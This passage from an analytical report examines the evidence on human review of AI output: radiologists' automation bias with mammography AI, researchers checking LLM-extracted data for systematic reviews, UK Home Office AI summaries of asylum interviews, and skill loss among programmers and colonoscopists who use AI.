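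Wrong marks did less damage. On the 14 images where the AI had marked something harmless, readers raised fewer false alarms than they had alone, and median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers had called suspicious without AI. The AI marked three areas and scored them 35, 35 and 10 out of 100 for suspicion, and only two readers then called the mammogram suspicious. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, the AI made readers less willing to recall women in both sets of cases, which helped healthy women but harmed those with cancer.

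Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers' eye movements did not change when the AI was right. In other experiments, correct marks did affect where people looked, but not in a consistent direction. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, which used 150 mammograms, readers were more accurate with AI, spent longer on the lesions and looked at less of the breast. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) found that three radiologists spent 4.9 seconds longer on chest X-rays with correct marks and looked at more of the lungs.

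Matsumoto and colleagues also included 12 X-rays that had a nodule or mass but no mark anywhere. One radiologist found eight of the 12 without the system but only two with it. The other two radiologists did slightly better with the system. The first radiologist had agreed with the AI on 95% of all cases, compared with 71% and 77% for the others. Twelve images are too few to say much about any one radiologist, but a reader like this could easily go unnoticed in a department's average.

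### A suggested category and a drafted report

The mammography experiments used marks on an image or a single suggested rating rather than drafted reports. In the best-known experiment on ratings, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), radiologists placed mammograms in a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers invented the suggested ratings, which were all correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

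| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Only the very experienced radiologists were much better at resisting wrong suggestions, and even they got more of those cases wrong than right. But the table exaggerates the damage because it doesn't compare these scores with those of radiologists working alone. Presumably, right suggestions raised the scores in one column and wrong ones lowered them in the other.

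Reading the image first may do little to stop radiologists accepting slightly wrong AI ratings. Pesapane and colleagues gave six breast radiologists in Milan 200 mammograms to read with an AI's ratings, after secretly shifting 30% of the ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the wrong ones in 36.1% of cases. When they judged the image first, they still abandoned a correct rating for the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Some of this deference may be reasonable, because neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart.

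Both figures roughly halved when a heatmap showed the areas that had influenced the AI. But the researchers had altered only the ratings, so the heatmaps may have been a clue that something was wrong. A real AI that misjudges an image would probably produce a heatmap that fits its mistake.

Errors should be easier to catch in an AI-drafted report than in a bare rating. A report may contain a dozen statements, many of them about a specific place in the image. If the draft describes fluid at the base of the left lung, the radiologist can look there and see whether it is true. If the AI only suggests category 2 and she thinks it is 4, she can see the conflict at once, but she has no reasons for the AI's rating to check against the image.

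If the draft leaves out a nodule, it contains no statement about the nodule that the radiologist could check against the image, and nothing that directs her to look there. Templates like the one in Aachen partly solve this because the AI has to enter "none" for any listed finding it doesn't detect, and the radiologist can check that entry, but they don't help with findings that aren't on the list.

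A hospital therefore can't use the figures from Dratsch and colleagues to estimate how many errors its radiologists would miss in drafted reports. The pilot by Acosta and colleagues comes closest to testing this, but it was far too small.

### How AI can help overall while reviewers miss more of its errors

The best evidence from breast screening is reassuring. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the ordinary group. Cancers found between screenings were no more common in the AI group (1.55 vs 1.76 per 1,000), which suggests that the radiologists using AI were not missing many cancers.

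This is compatible with the British experiment. Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that 100 women have cancer and the AI marks 80 of the tumours. Radiologists find 75% of those 80 without the AI and 90% with it. Of the 20 that the AI misses, they find 71% without it and 39% with it, which are the British figures.

| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by the AI (80) | 60 | 72 |
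| Missed by the AI (20) | 14 | 8 |
| All 100 cancers | 74 | 80 |

The AI helps 12 women and harms six. A hospital should still use it, but can't count on its radiologists to catch the cancers the AI misses, because they now find fewer than half of them. If a software update or a new X-ray machine makes the AI worse, the benefit shrinks when the hospital most needs its radiologists to notice. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna whose editorial Hall quotes, therefore recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local images.

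A radiologist with the image in view can correct any error that the image reveals, including an omission, while the official who has only a summary can't. She can also easily check the findings the draft states. But she may still not search parts of the image that the draft doesn't mention, or she may see a spot and accept the draft's incorrect label for it.

Having the image in view also doesn't guarantee that the radiologist will know the case afterwards. These experiments assessed reports, ratings and eye movements, but none tested whether the radiologist could describe what she had seen once the image and report were closed. A surgeon who phones about a scan the next day is in effect testing this recall, and the radiologist will often have to reopen the image to answer.

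## Researchers verifying data that an AI extracted from medical studies

Researchers who check data that an AI extracted from medical studies have an easier job than radiologists who check AI drafts. The researchers have a form that lists what to look for, while a radiologist has to search the whole image for anything the draft left out. The researchers' work provides the best evidence that people can check AI output without losing accuracy.

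A *systematic review* gathers all the studies on a medical question, such as whether nerve blocks reduce pain after heart surgery, and combines their results. Researchers read each study's published article and fill in a form with details such as how many people took part, what treatment each group received and how many got better. This step, called *data extraction*, can take from less than an hour to more than six and a half hours per article, according to research cited in Macnamara's *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (2026).

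Normally one person extracts the data and another checks the form against the article. Cochrane, known for its rigorous standards, requires two people to extract the results independently, according to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026). Mistakes are common either way. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025) cites error rates of 34% to 36% for one person working alone, 16% to 24% for one person plus a checker, and 14% to 16% for two independent extractors.

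A meta-analysis averages the results of several trials and gives more weight to the more precise ones. If a researcher types a trial's standard deviation as 1.1 instead of 11.1, that trial may count for far more than it should. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines on using AI in reviews, warns that a wrong or missing number can corrupt the combined result without anyone noticing.

### Extracting the same studies twice

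*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) tested AI extraction within six systematic reviews that were already under way. The reviews covered 63 studies and 9,341 items of data. In one team, one person extracted the data and another checked it, as is usual. In a second team, one of three versions of Anthropic's Claude (2.1, 3 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the data and a person checked it.

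Adjudicators then compared the two sets of data without knowing which team had used AI. An earlier presentation by Gartlehner (2024), *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes how they worked. The first adjudicator looked for substantive differences, checked the article, and decided which team was wrong and how serious the error was. The second reviewed every disagreement, and a third settled any differences between the first two adjudicators. They classed an error as major if it could lead to wrong conclusions if uncorrected.

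The table combines the published results with the breakdown in Gartlehner's 2025 presentation.

| | AI extraction, human check | Human extraction, human check |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data assigned to the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

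The team using AI made slightly fewer errors and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Missed data made up about six in ten errors in both teams. Fabricated data appear slightly more common with AI, but the published precision, which measures how far the extracted values can be trusted, was slightly higher with AI (99.2%) than without (98.9%).

The accuracy advantage is less certain than 9,341 items might suggest. The published confidence intervals are as narrow as if every item were independent, but items from the same study tend to be easy or hard together. In the first two reviews to finish, the team using AI got 5.5% and 13.6% of items wrong, compared with 6.5% and 15.4% for the human-only team. Error rates therefore varied much more by topic than by method. A preprint of the study, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that AI can improve accuracy, but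 the published version concludes only that AI assistance "may offer a viable, more efficient alternative".

The AI-assisted method was faster in five of the six reviews, but in the one on nerve blocks it took 85 minutes per study instead of 60. Gartlehner and colleagues found it hard to track time consistently.

Both error rates may be too low, because the adjudicators consulted the articles to settle disagreements. If both teams missed the same result, their forms would agree and nobody would have had a reason to look for it.

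Unlike the trials of hospital notes, the study also doesn't compare writing with editing. In both teams, the last step was for a person to correct a completed form. Claude had filled in the form in one team, and another person working directly from the article had done so in the other. The results therefore show that Claude's forms were at least as accurate as human forms after checking, but not whether an individual researcher catches more by extracting data or by verifying it.

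*Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* describes a test closer to that question. Two people each extracted data from five studies by hand and corrected an AI's extractions from five others. They did better with the AI, but two people are too few to answer the question.

### Why a form is easier to check than a summary

A researcher checking a form that an AI has filled in has already agreed with her colleagues on what information it should contain. If one box is for the number of participants and the AI has entered 126, she can find the number in the article, compare the two and move on. She can do this accurately without keeping the rest of the study in mind. An official checking a summary of an interview, by contrast, has to decide what each sentence claims, find the relevant passages and consider what is missing.

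Verification works best when the researcher knows where to look in the article. Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *EviSearch* that without a reference to the source, a researcher can verify a value only by rereading the article. Their system gives a page and a quotation for every value and usually highlights the relevant part of the page. But the quotation may not contain the value. In one of Gartlehner's examples, Claude reported that 17 people in a placebo group were women. The article gave figures only for men, so Claude had subtracted the men from the total. Anyone checking the answer would need to see that calculation.

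A form also makes some omissions visible, because an empty box is hard to overlook. People who looked at the incomplete diagram of car faults, by contrast, hardly noticed the missing branches. Checking an omission can still be slow. If the AI enters "not reported", no single passage can confirm it, so the researcher has to search the whole article.

An AI can omit data without leaving a blank on the extraction form. Forms often have a table with one row for each combination of treatment group, outcome and date of measurement. If the AI leaves out the six-month results, the table just has fewer rows. Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *EviStreams*, found 298 genuine AI errors in a sample of 52 studies, chosen mostly because the AI had done badly on them. In 75 cases the AI had left out an entire row, and in 63 it had marked something as not reported when the article reported it.

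The other 160 errors mostly involved real numbers in the wrong context, such as a result for the wrong treatment group or date. A person who looks only for a matching number can miss these errors, because the number does appear in the article. To catch them, Ahuja and colleagues included a separate AI step that answers the question from the cited page before comparing its answer with the proposed value.

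### Items that need judgement

How well Elicit, an AI research tool, extracts data depends heavily on the type of information. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (2025), Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues compared Elicit's output on 20 randomised trials with summaries that trained researchers had written for a nursing website. They judged whether Elicit had given more correct information than the researchers, the same information, only part of it, or something different or wrong. The table shows four of the seven kinds of information they compared.

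| | More | Same | Part | Different or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study design | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of participants | 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Treatments compared | 1 | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| Effects of the treatment | 1 | 0 | 19 | 0 |

A trial may report dozens of effects, and someone has to choose which to include in a summary. When the AI tool Elicit summarized the effects, it left out important information for 19 of the 20 trials, but none of its summaries was classed as wrong. A reviewer who checked only whether each statement was true could have approved them all. Bianchi and colleagues note that Elicit may have selected different information from what the researchers considered important. They tested the tool in 2024, before its developers improved how it reads tables, and assessed its output without correcting it first.

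A second test showed a similar pattern. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit and ChatGPT with human extraction on 30 articles. Elicit found the study design every time. Each review had a different main outcome, for which Elicit gave satisfactory answers in 77% of cases and ChatGPT in 80%.

Assessing a study's *risk of bias*, the chance that flaws in its design or conduct distorted its results, is even harder than extracting its data. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed tests of older AI systems and found a median error rate of 14% for extracting data and 27% for assessing risk of bias.

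A supporting quotation gives less protection when the AI is judging a trial's risk of bias. Macnamara describes a test by Lai and colleagues in which two AI systems assessed the risk of bias in clinical trials. In 57% of their errors, the AI had correctly identified the rationale but still reached the wrong judgement. A researcher could confirm that the quotation was genuine and relevant, yet approve a conclusion that didn't follow from it. To catch the error, she has to know, for example, why a particular way of assigning patients to groups could bias the results.

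### Newer models

Recent tests suggest that newer AI systems make fewer errors on routine items but still omit details. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, had two models extract 384 items from eight studies of repeat knee surgery. Both models were fully correct on 315 items (82%). In most errors, the models left out minor details, especially about the surgery. The article reports that at least one model was correct on 95% of items, but its detailed results add up to 339 items, or 88%.

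Vivekanantha and colleagues suggest using disagreements between the models to decide what people should check. That would save time, but a team that checked only the disagreements would have missed 27 cases in which both models gave the same incomplete answer.

Ahuja and colleagues also direct people to values that their AI agents disagree on or that a further AI check couldn't confirm. These values make up 15.6% of the items and contain 40% of the errors. Correcting all of those errors would raise accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, but the other 60% of errors would remain in items that nobody had looked at.

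Kosuri and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 125 studies from completed reviews. The models scored between 0.74 and 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that falls when a model misses data or gets it wrong. Scores depended much more on the subject than on the model. Detailed instructions sometimes made a large difference. On a form about tests for oral cancer, Claude scored 0.72 with full instructions and 0.25 with only basic descriptions of each item. The expert who writes those instructions needs to know how such studies report their results, even if the AI does the extraction.

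Some of the apparent AI errors were mistakes in the human data. Kosuri and colleagues examined 1,003 differences between the AI's answers and the published reviews' data. The AI was wrong in about 30% of them. In another 27%, the human data were wrong, blank or incorrectly marked as not reported, even though two people had extracted them independently, which is Cochrane's preferred method.

In *EviStreams*, two reviewers check each form without seeing each other's answers, which keeps them from influencing each other. But both see the AI's answers, so they can both accept the same mistake. The same can happen when two radiologists edit the same AI draft.

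People still find errors in the output of more recent models. *ReviewPilot* (2026), which describes a system using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, reports that checks against the sources restored missing participant counts and removed labels that the studies didn't support. The planned study in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* would offer a better comparison with Gartlehner and colleagues' results. One team will check data that Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted from 100 trials of treatments for children, and another will extract data from the same trials without AI.

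### Accurate forms and flawed studies

Gartlehner and colleagues measured the quality of the finished work, one of the four outcomes that matter when people review AI drafts. They didn't test what the people checking the forms understood about the studies, or whether those people could still extract data well without AI.

A researcher can confirm that every number the AI extracted is correct and still miss a serious flaw in the study. Suppose a trial begins with 100 patients in each group but has results for 98 on the placebo and only 61 on the drug. The researcher finds all four numbers in the article and approves them. Someone trying to understand the trial would ask why 39 patients on the drug have no results. If they left because they were getting worse, the drug may look much better than it is.

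Systematic reviews are supposed to include a separate assessment of each study's quality, which could catch this. Macnamara writes that reviews in psychology often neglect that step, and that teams focused on speed may have even less reason to do it. She also warns that AI extraction can give researchers the false impression that they have considered everything known about a study. A careful researcher also checks the article's supplementary files and the plan the investigators registered in advance. If the plan named a different main outcome, the investigators may have changed it after seeing the results. An AI that reads only the article can extract all the requested data correctly and still miss that difference.

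The human-only method doesn't guarantee understanding either. In the standard process that Vivekanantha and colleagues describe, junior researchers such as medical students extract the data and a more senior colleague checks it. The person who interprets the results may therefore be relying on a table that other people filled in. But someone on the team had to work through each article to fill it in. When an AI fills in the table and highlights the evidence, a team can finish a review without anyone reading some of the studies in full.

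To avoid this, Helms Andersen and colleagues propose that one person extract the data independently, an AI replace the second extractor, and another person resolve the differences. This would save less time than having someone check the AI's form, but one researcher would still have to work from the article.

Macnamara proposes randomly assigning skilled researchers to work without AI or to use it as an assistant, a second extractor or a judge, then comparing their errors. The same experiment could test understanding if some of the studies had serious flaws that the extraction form didn't ask about. The experimenters could then take away the articles and forms and ask the researchers which studies they trusted least, and why.

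## Summaries of asylum interviews in the UK Home Office

Officials who decide asylum claims in the UK must read all the evidence. The Home Office, the country's interior ministry, now also gives them an AI summary of each claimant's interview, and expects this to cut the time they spend on the transcript.

### From interview to decision

People who claim asylum explain in a long interview why they fear returning home. Staff usually record it and type up a transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, according to Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026). The Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns the transcript into a short summary. An official called a decision-maker then grants or refuses the claim. Applicants who are refused can normally appeal to a tribunal.

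The decision-maker may never have met the claimant. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the official inspector's report, includes a survey of 252 decision-makers, 73% of whom always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also decides the claim. For these officials, the summary is a reminder of an interview they conducted, but a colleague who wasn't there may read it before any other account of the testimony.

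Asylum decision-makers don't edit or sign the AI summary, and their job doesn't require them to go through it line by line, whereas a doctor has to correct an AI-drafted letter before sending it under her own name. A mistake in the summary does harm if it changes what decision-makers believe about the claimant or which parts of the transcript they read closely.

A reviewer can always check a summary against the interview transcript and recording, because the Home Office keeps both. In the pilot, however, the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple.

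### The 2024 pilot

The main evidence on the tool is the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The pilot ran for two eight-week periods in the same two offices, which the Home Office chose because they were available. In the first period, 60 decision-makers had the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 had it and 15 did not. Decision-makers with the tool logged 334 cases, and those without it logged 95.

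On average, the group with the tool spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Participants reported these times themselves. The Home Office doesn't mention assigning participants to groups at random, so the group with the tool may have had quicker readers or simpler cases.

The Home Office surveyed users after each period but analysed only the 26 replies from the first, because just six people answered the second survey. Of the 26, 77% felt the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Six of the 26 (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries, and both ministers and campaigners have since quoted that percentage.

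To see whether the tool affected decisions, reviewers applied the department's usual quality test to a sample of cases from each group. Similar proportions passed, and the Home Office concluded that the tool had no apparent effect on quality. It didn't publish the size of the sample. Even if the reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases and about half had passed, a difference of about 11 percentage points could have gone undetected by chance.

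The quality test is also crude. Tuckett reports that when senior caseworkers checked assessments of decisions in the year to October 2025, they rated only 38% of the assessments satisfactory. An assessor who relies on the finished decision may also overlook testimony left out of it.

The Home Office interviewed 11 users to check for over-reliance, and none felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence against over-reliance, because people who edited AI drafts of personal messages did not notice how much of the AI's style they had kept.

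### The errors that users never saw

Technical specialists read every summary before the decision-makers did. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. This protected the claimants, but it also removed the errors that decision-makers would have had to catch. The pilot therefore gives a rough idea of how often the tool produces a bad summary, but not of how often a decision-maker would notice one.

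The Home Office could have tested this without putting anyone at risk by using closed cases, mixing the rejected summaries with good ones, and asking decision-makers to work through the files as usual. If the tool produced about 334 summaries, the number of cases in the log, the specialists rejected roughly 30, which is enough for a useful first estimate.

The screening may also have inflated the time saving, because users in the pilot had less reason to spend time dealing with mistakes. An official who finds a mistake in a summary has to resolve it using the transcript, and may read the next few summaries more suspiciously.

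### What happened after the rollout

Accounts of when the tool came into use differ. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by Open Rights Group, a digital rights group that opposes the tool, gave January 2026 as the planned date. In March, the group's legal opinion described the tool as apparently already in use. But on 20 April, Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, told Parliament in an answer that the department had not yet rolled it out (Norris 2026, *Asylum*). A second answer, also titled *Asylum* (Norris 2026), gives 27 April as the day the tool became operational. It was still in use in October.

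Norris's second answer was to an MP who had asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. He pointed to the duty to read all the evidence and to regular quality checks on interviews and decisions. He didn't mention anyone screening the summaries before caseworkers saw them, as specialists had in the pilot. Decision-makers now have to catch bad summaries themselves, and the pilot didn't test whether they can.

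Home Office specialists checked a sample of 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 45 (22%) failed a first review. The specialists reviewed 56 a second time, and 30 failed, or 15% of the original sample, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, from the immigration law news service EIN. Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked about 0.3% of all summaries, but it bases this on the number of cases the department handles. The Home Office hasn't published how many summaries the tool produced, so the true share may be higher.

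The tool may do worse in live use than in the pilot, where 9% of summaries failed, as Open Rights Group concludes, but the two tests were different. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's explanation of the test for live use. A summary fails if specialists judge it no use for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score for that doesn't fail a summary by itself. A summary with a serious omission could therefore pass if it reads well and contains no false statements, although a specialist could still reject it as useless.

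Illingworth also reports that the inbox for caseworkers to report problems received seven messages in four months. If the tool produced only 10,000 summaries in that time and 15% were unfit for use, caseworkers would have reported fewer than one in 200 of the 1,500 bad summaries. Many may have spotted a mistake, relied on the transcript and not bothered to report it, so the Home Office can't use the inbox to tell how many they missed.

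### Twenty-three minutes and the duty to read everything

Norris told Parliament in April that decision-makers must read "all evidence and case notes specific to the claimant" before deciding a claim. A month earlier, in another answer titled *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), he had cited the 23 minutes the tool saves on reviewing a transcript.

Critics think these claims conflict. In their legal opinion, the barristers find it hard to see how officials could save time if they had to read the whole transcript to confirm each summary. Illingworth argues that a summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. Both overstate the conflict, because an official could save time and still read everything.

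For a 40-page transcript, the pilot's averages would work out at 108 seconds per page without the tool and about 74 seconds with it. Reading a 300-word page at 240 words a minute takes 75 seconds, so users could just about have read every page, with hardly any time to stop and think. The Home Office hasn't published the average length of the transcripts, so users may have had more time per page than this, or too little to read everything.

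Officials may simply read faster once they know what a claim is about. Users in the pilot said the summary orientated them. The danger is that they hurry through the parts the summary doesn't mention, much as radiologists saved time on the X-rays where the AI had found nothing.

Officials may also re-read transcripts less. An official who interviewed a man in March and decides his claim in June has to relearn the case, and the Home Office says it designed the tool partly for this. Users called the summary a refresher. The official can meet her duty by reading the transcript once and using the summary afterwards. But by June she will have forgotten much of the interview, so if the summary leaves out a second arrest, she may not remember it.

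Less writing is a weaker explanation for the time saved. Officials could copy facts from the summary instead of making their own notes, but the pilot measured time spent reviewing transcripts, which would include note-taking only if officials logged it as part of the review.

Finally, some officials may break the rule by skipping parts of the transcript. Pressure at work may tempt them to do so. In the inspector's survey, 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work over its quality, and 86% disagreed that their targets were set at the right level. Only six of the 252 had used the tool when the survey took place in July 2025, so it is evidence of the pressure on officials but not of how they use summaries. Some users in the pilot also said the tool saved them little time because the summary had no references, which suggests they were still searching the transcript.

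Less re-reading fits the users' own descriptions best, at least for officials who conducted the interview. Skipped reading is a greater worry for those who didn't, since they have no memory of the conversation to fall back on. The published data can't settle how much each contributes, but the Home Office could find out:

| Explanation | Compatible with reading everything? | Evidence that would support it |
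|---|---|---|
| Faster reading | Yes | Officials open every page but spend less time on each, and can answer questions about passages missing from the summary |
| Less re-reading | Yes | Officials read the transcript once in full and return to it less often; those who did the interview save the most time |
| Less writing | Yes | Separate timings show a saving on notes, and the summary's wording turns up in notes and decisions |
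| Skipped reading | No | Officials leave pages unopened, or can't answer questions about passages missing from the summary |

Computer logs alone wouldn't be enough, because an official can open a page without reading it. She would have to answer the questions before deciding the claim, without looking at the summary or the transcript.

### The legal dispute

Open Rights Group commissioned its legal opinion from three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. It is advice to a campaign group, not a court ruling. They accept that using the tool is lawful in principle, and write that "no issue would arise" if a decision-maker uses the summary as an aid but properly considers the whole transcript. If she relies on the summary instead and it omits something relevant, she may breach her legal duty to consider all the relevant evidence. Whether a particular decision is lawful could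 therefore depend on how much of the transcript the decision-maker read, which the Home Office doesn't appear to record.

The barristers also argue that the Home Office must investigate how accurate the tool is and how it affects decisions before relying on it. They would measure quality by whether the summaries pick out the relevant facts. They argue that fairness gives claimants a right to know about the summary and to see it. A claimant is the person most likely to notice that an important event is missing. The barristers also see risks under data protection and equality law, according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*.

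In June 2026, Alsherif and Deen objected in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers don't have to check the AI's output against the source. This doesn't necessarily contradict Norris, because an official can read the summary and then the whole transcript without comparing them. Alsherif and Deen add that the Home Office confirmed it hadn't followed the government's own AI guidance, which calls for meaningful human control, as do the EU's rules on human oversight. In October, Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* called on the department to suspend the tool and commission an independent audit.

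One of the campaign's arguments is weak because it relies on figures that can't show whether the tool saves time on a transcript. Open Rights Group points out that the Home Office made 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the time from interview to decision rose by 29%. But the number of decisions also depends on staffing and how many people are waiting, and the department had already cut its backlog considerably by the end of 2025.

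The Home Office's main reply is that people make the decisions and the tool only assists them. It gave the same reason for not telling claimants about the summaries, adding that the decision-maker must still review the full transcript. Illingworth reports that the department considers an independent audit premature while the tool is in early deployment. The department has also withheld information about how it evaluated the pilots, and the information regulator, the ICO, upheld that refusal in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

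More evidence may come from the Home Office or the borders inspector. A Home Office spokesperson said in October that the department had committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The inspector had also asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing topics for next year's inspections.

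The barristers suggest a tool that would index the transcript instead of summarising it. For example, it might list the paragraphs in which a claimant describes being tortured and leave the official to read them. The official would get the facts in the claimant's words, or the interpreter's, and could easily spot a wrong entry, though an index can leave out a paragraph just as a summary can.

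## Whether working with AI weakens the skill needed to check it

The Home Office began using its summary tool in April 2026, so most of the officials who have it learned to work through interview transcripts without it. If the tool stays, their successors may never work without it. Someone who can't make sense of a transcript on her own will struggle to judge a summary of it, so the quality of human review depends partly on how years of using AI affect the reviewer's own ability.

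An official who does badly on a day when the AI tool is out of service may have joined after it arrived and never learned the skill. She may have lost some of the skill for lack of practice, which is *skill loss* in the strict sense. Or she may be as able as ever but make less effort because working alone now feels slow. Her performance over the following weeks would show which explanation is right. Her effort should recover once she gets used to working alone, a weakened skill should return with practice, and a skill she never had will need teaching. Most experiments test people only once after the AI is taken away, which makes these explanations hard to tell apart.

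### Learning a task with AI

The best evidence on whether AI stops people from learning a skill in the first place comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two small tasks with Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before, but all had more than a year's experience with Python, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution on request. The others had only the instructions and a web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work fast, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

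The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17 and equals about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). Developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant. All of them completed both tasks, whereas four of the 26 without AI ran out of time on the second, so the AI group learned less despite getting further through the material.

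The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. A plausible explanation is that developers without AI got more practice fixing errors. The median developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median developer with AI. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught people what the quiz later tested.

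Some people used the AI and still learned. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
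| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Weighted by group size, the 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as the developers without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. This doesn't prove that asking for explanations protects learning. The groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the AI, so the more skilled or curious ones may have asked better questions.

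Still, two of the rows resemble reviewing a draft. The pair with the highest scores let the AI write first and then asked questions about what it had written, as a conscientious reviewer might. The four who had the AI write everything did the same but asked no questions. The extra effort of typing out the AI's code by hand didn't seem to help, since people who did so scored about the same as those who pasted it.

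The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show how long the disadvantage lasts. Knowledge at Wharton describes an experiment with a longer follow-up, in which students training to play a game could get AI help whenever they wanted. The resulting gap in performance was still there in tests several weeks after the training ended. The students told the researchers they knew that overusing the help would hurt their learning, but they still used it when they faced a difficult position.

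### Doctors with decades of practice

Developers who have never used Trio have no skill with it to lose, so researchers looking for skill loss need to study experts who did the job well before AI arrived. The best-known study of this kind concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyze the video and mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of doctors' performance is their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

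Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before they had the AI and the three months after.

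The detection rate in unaided examinations fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres.

The study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI, so other changes over those months could have caused the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors may miss more.

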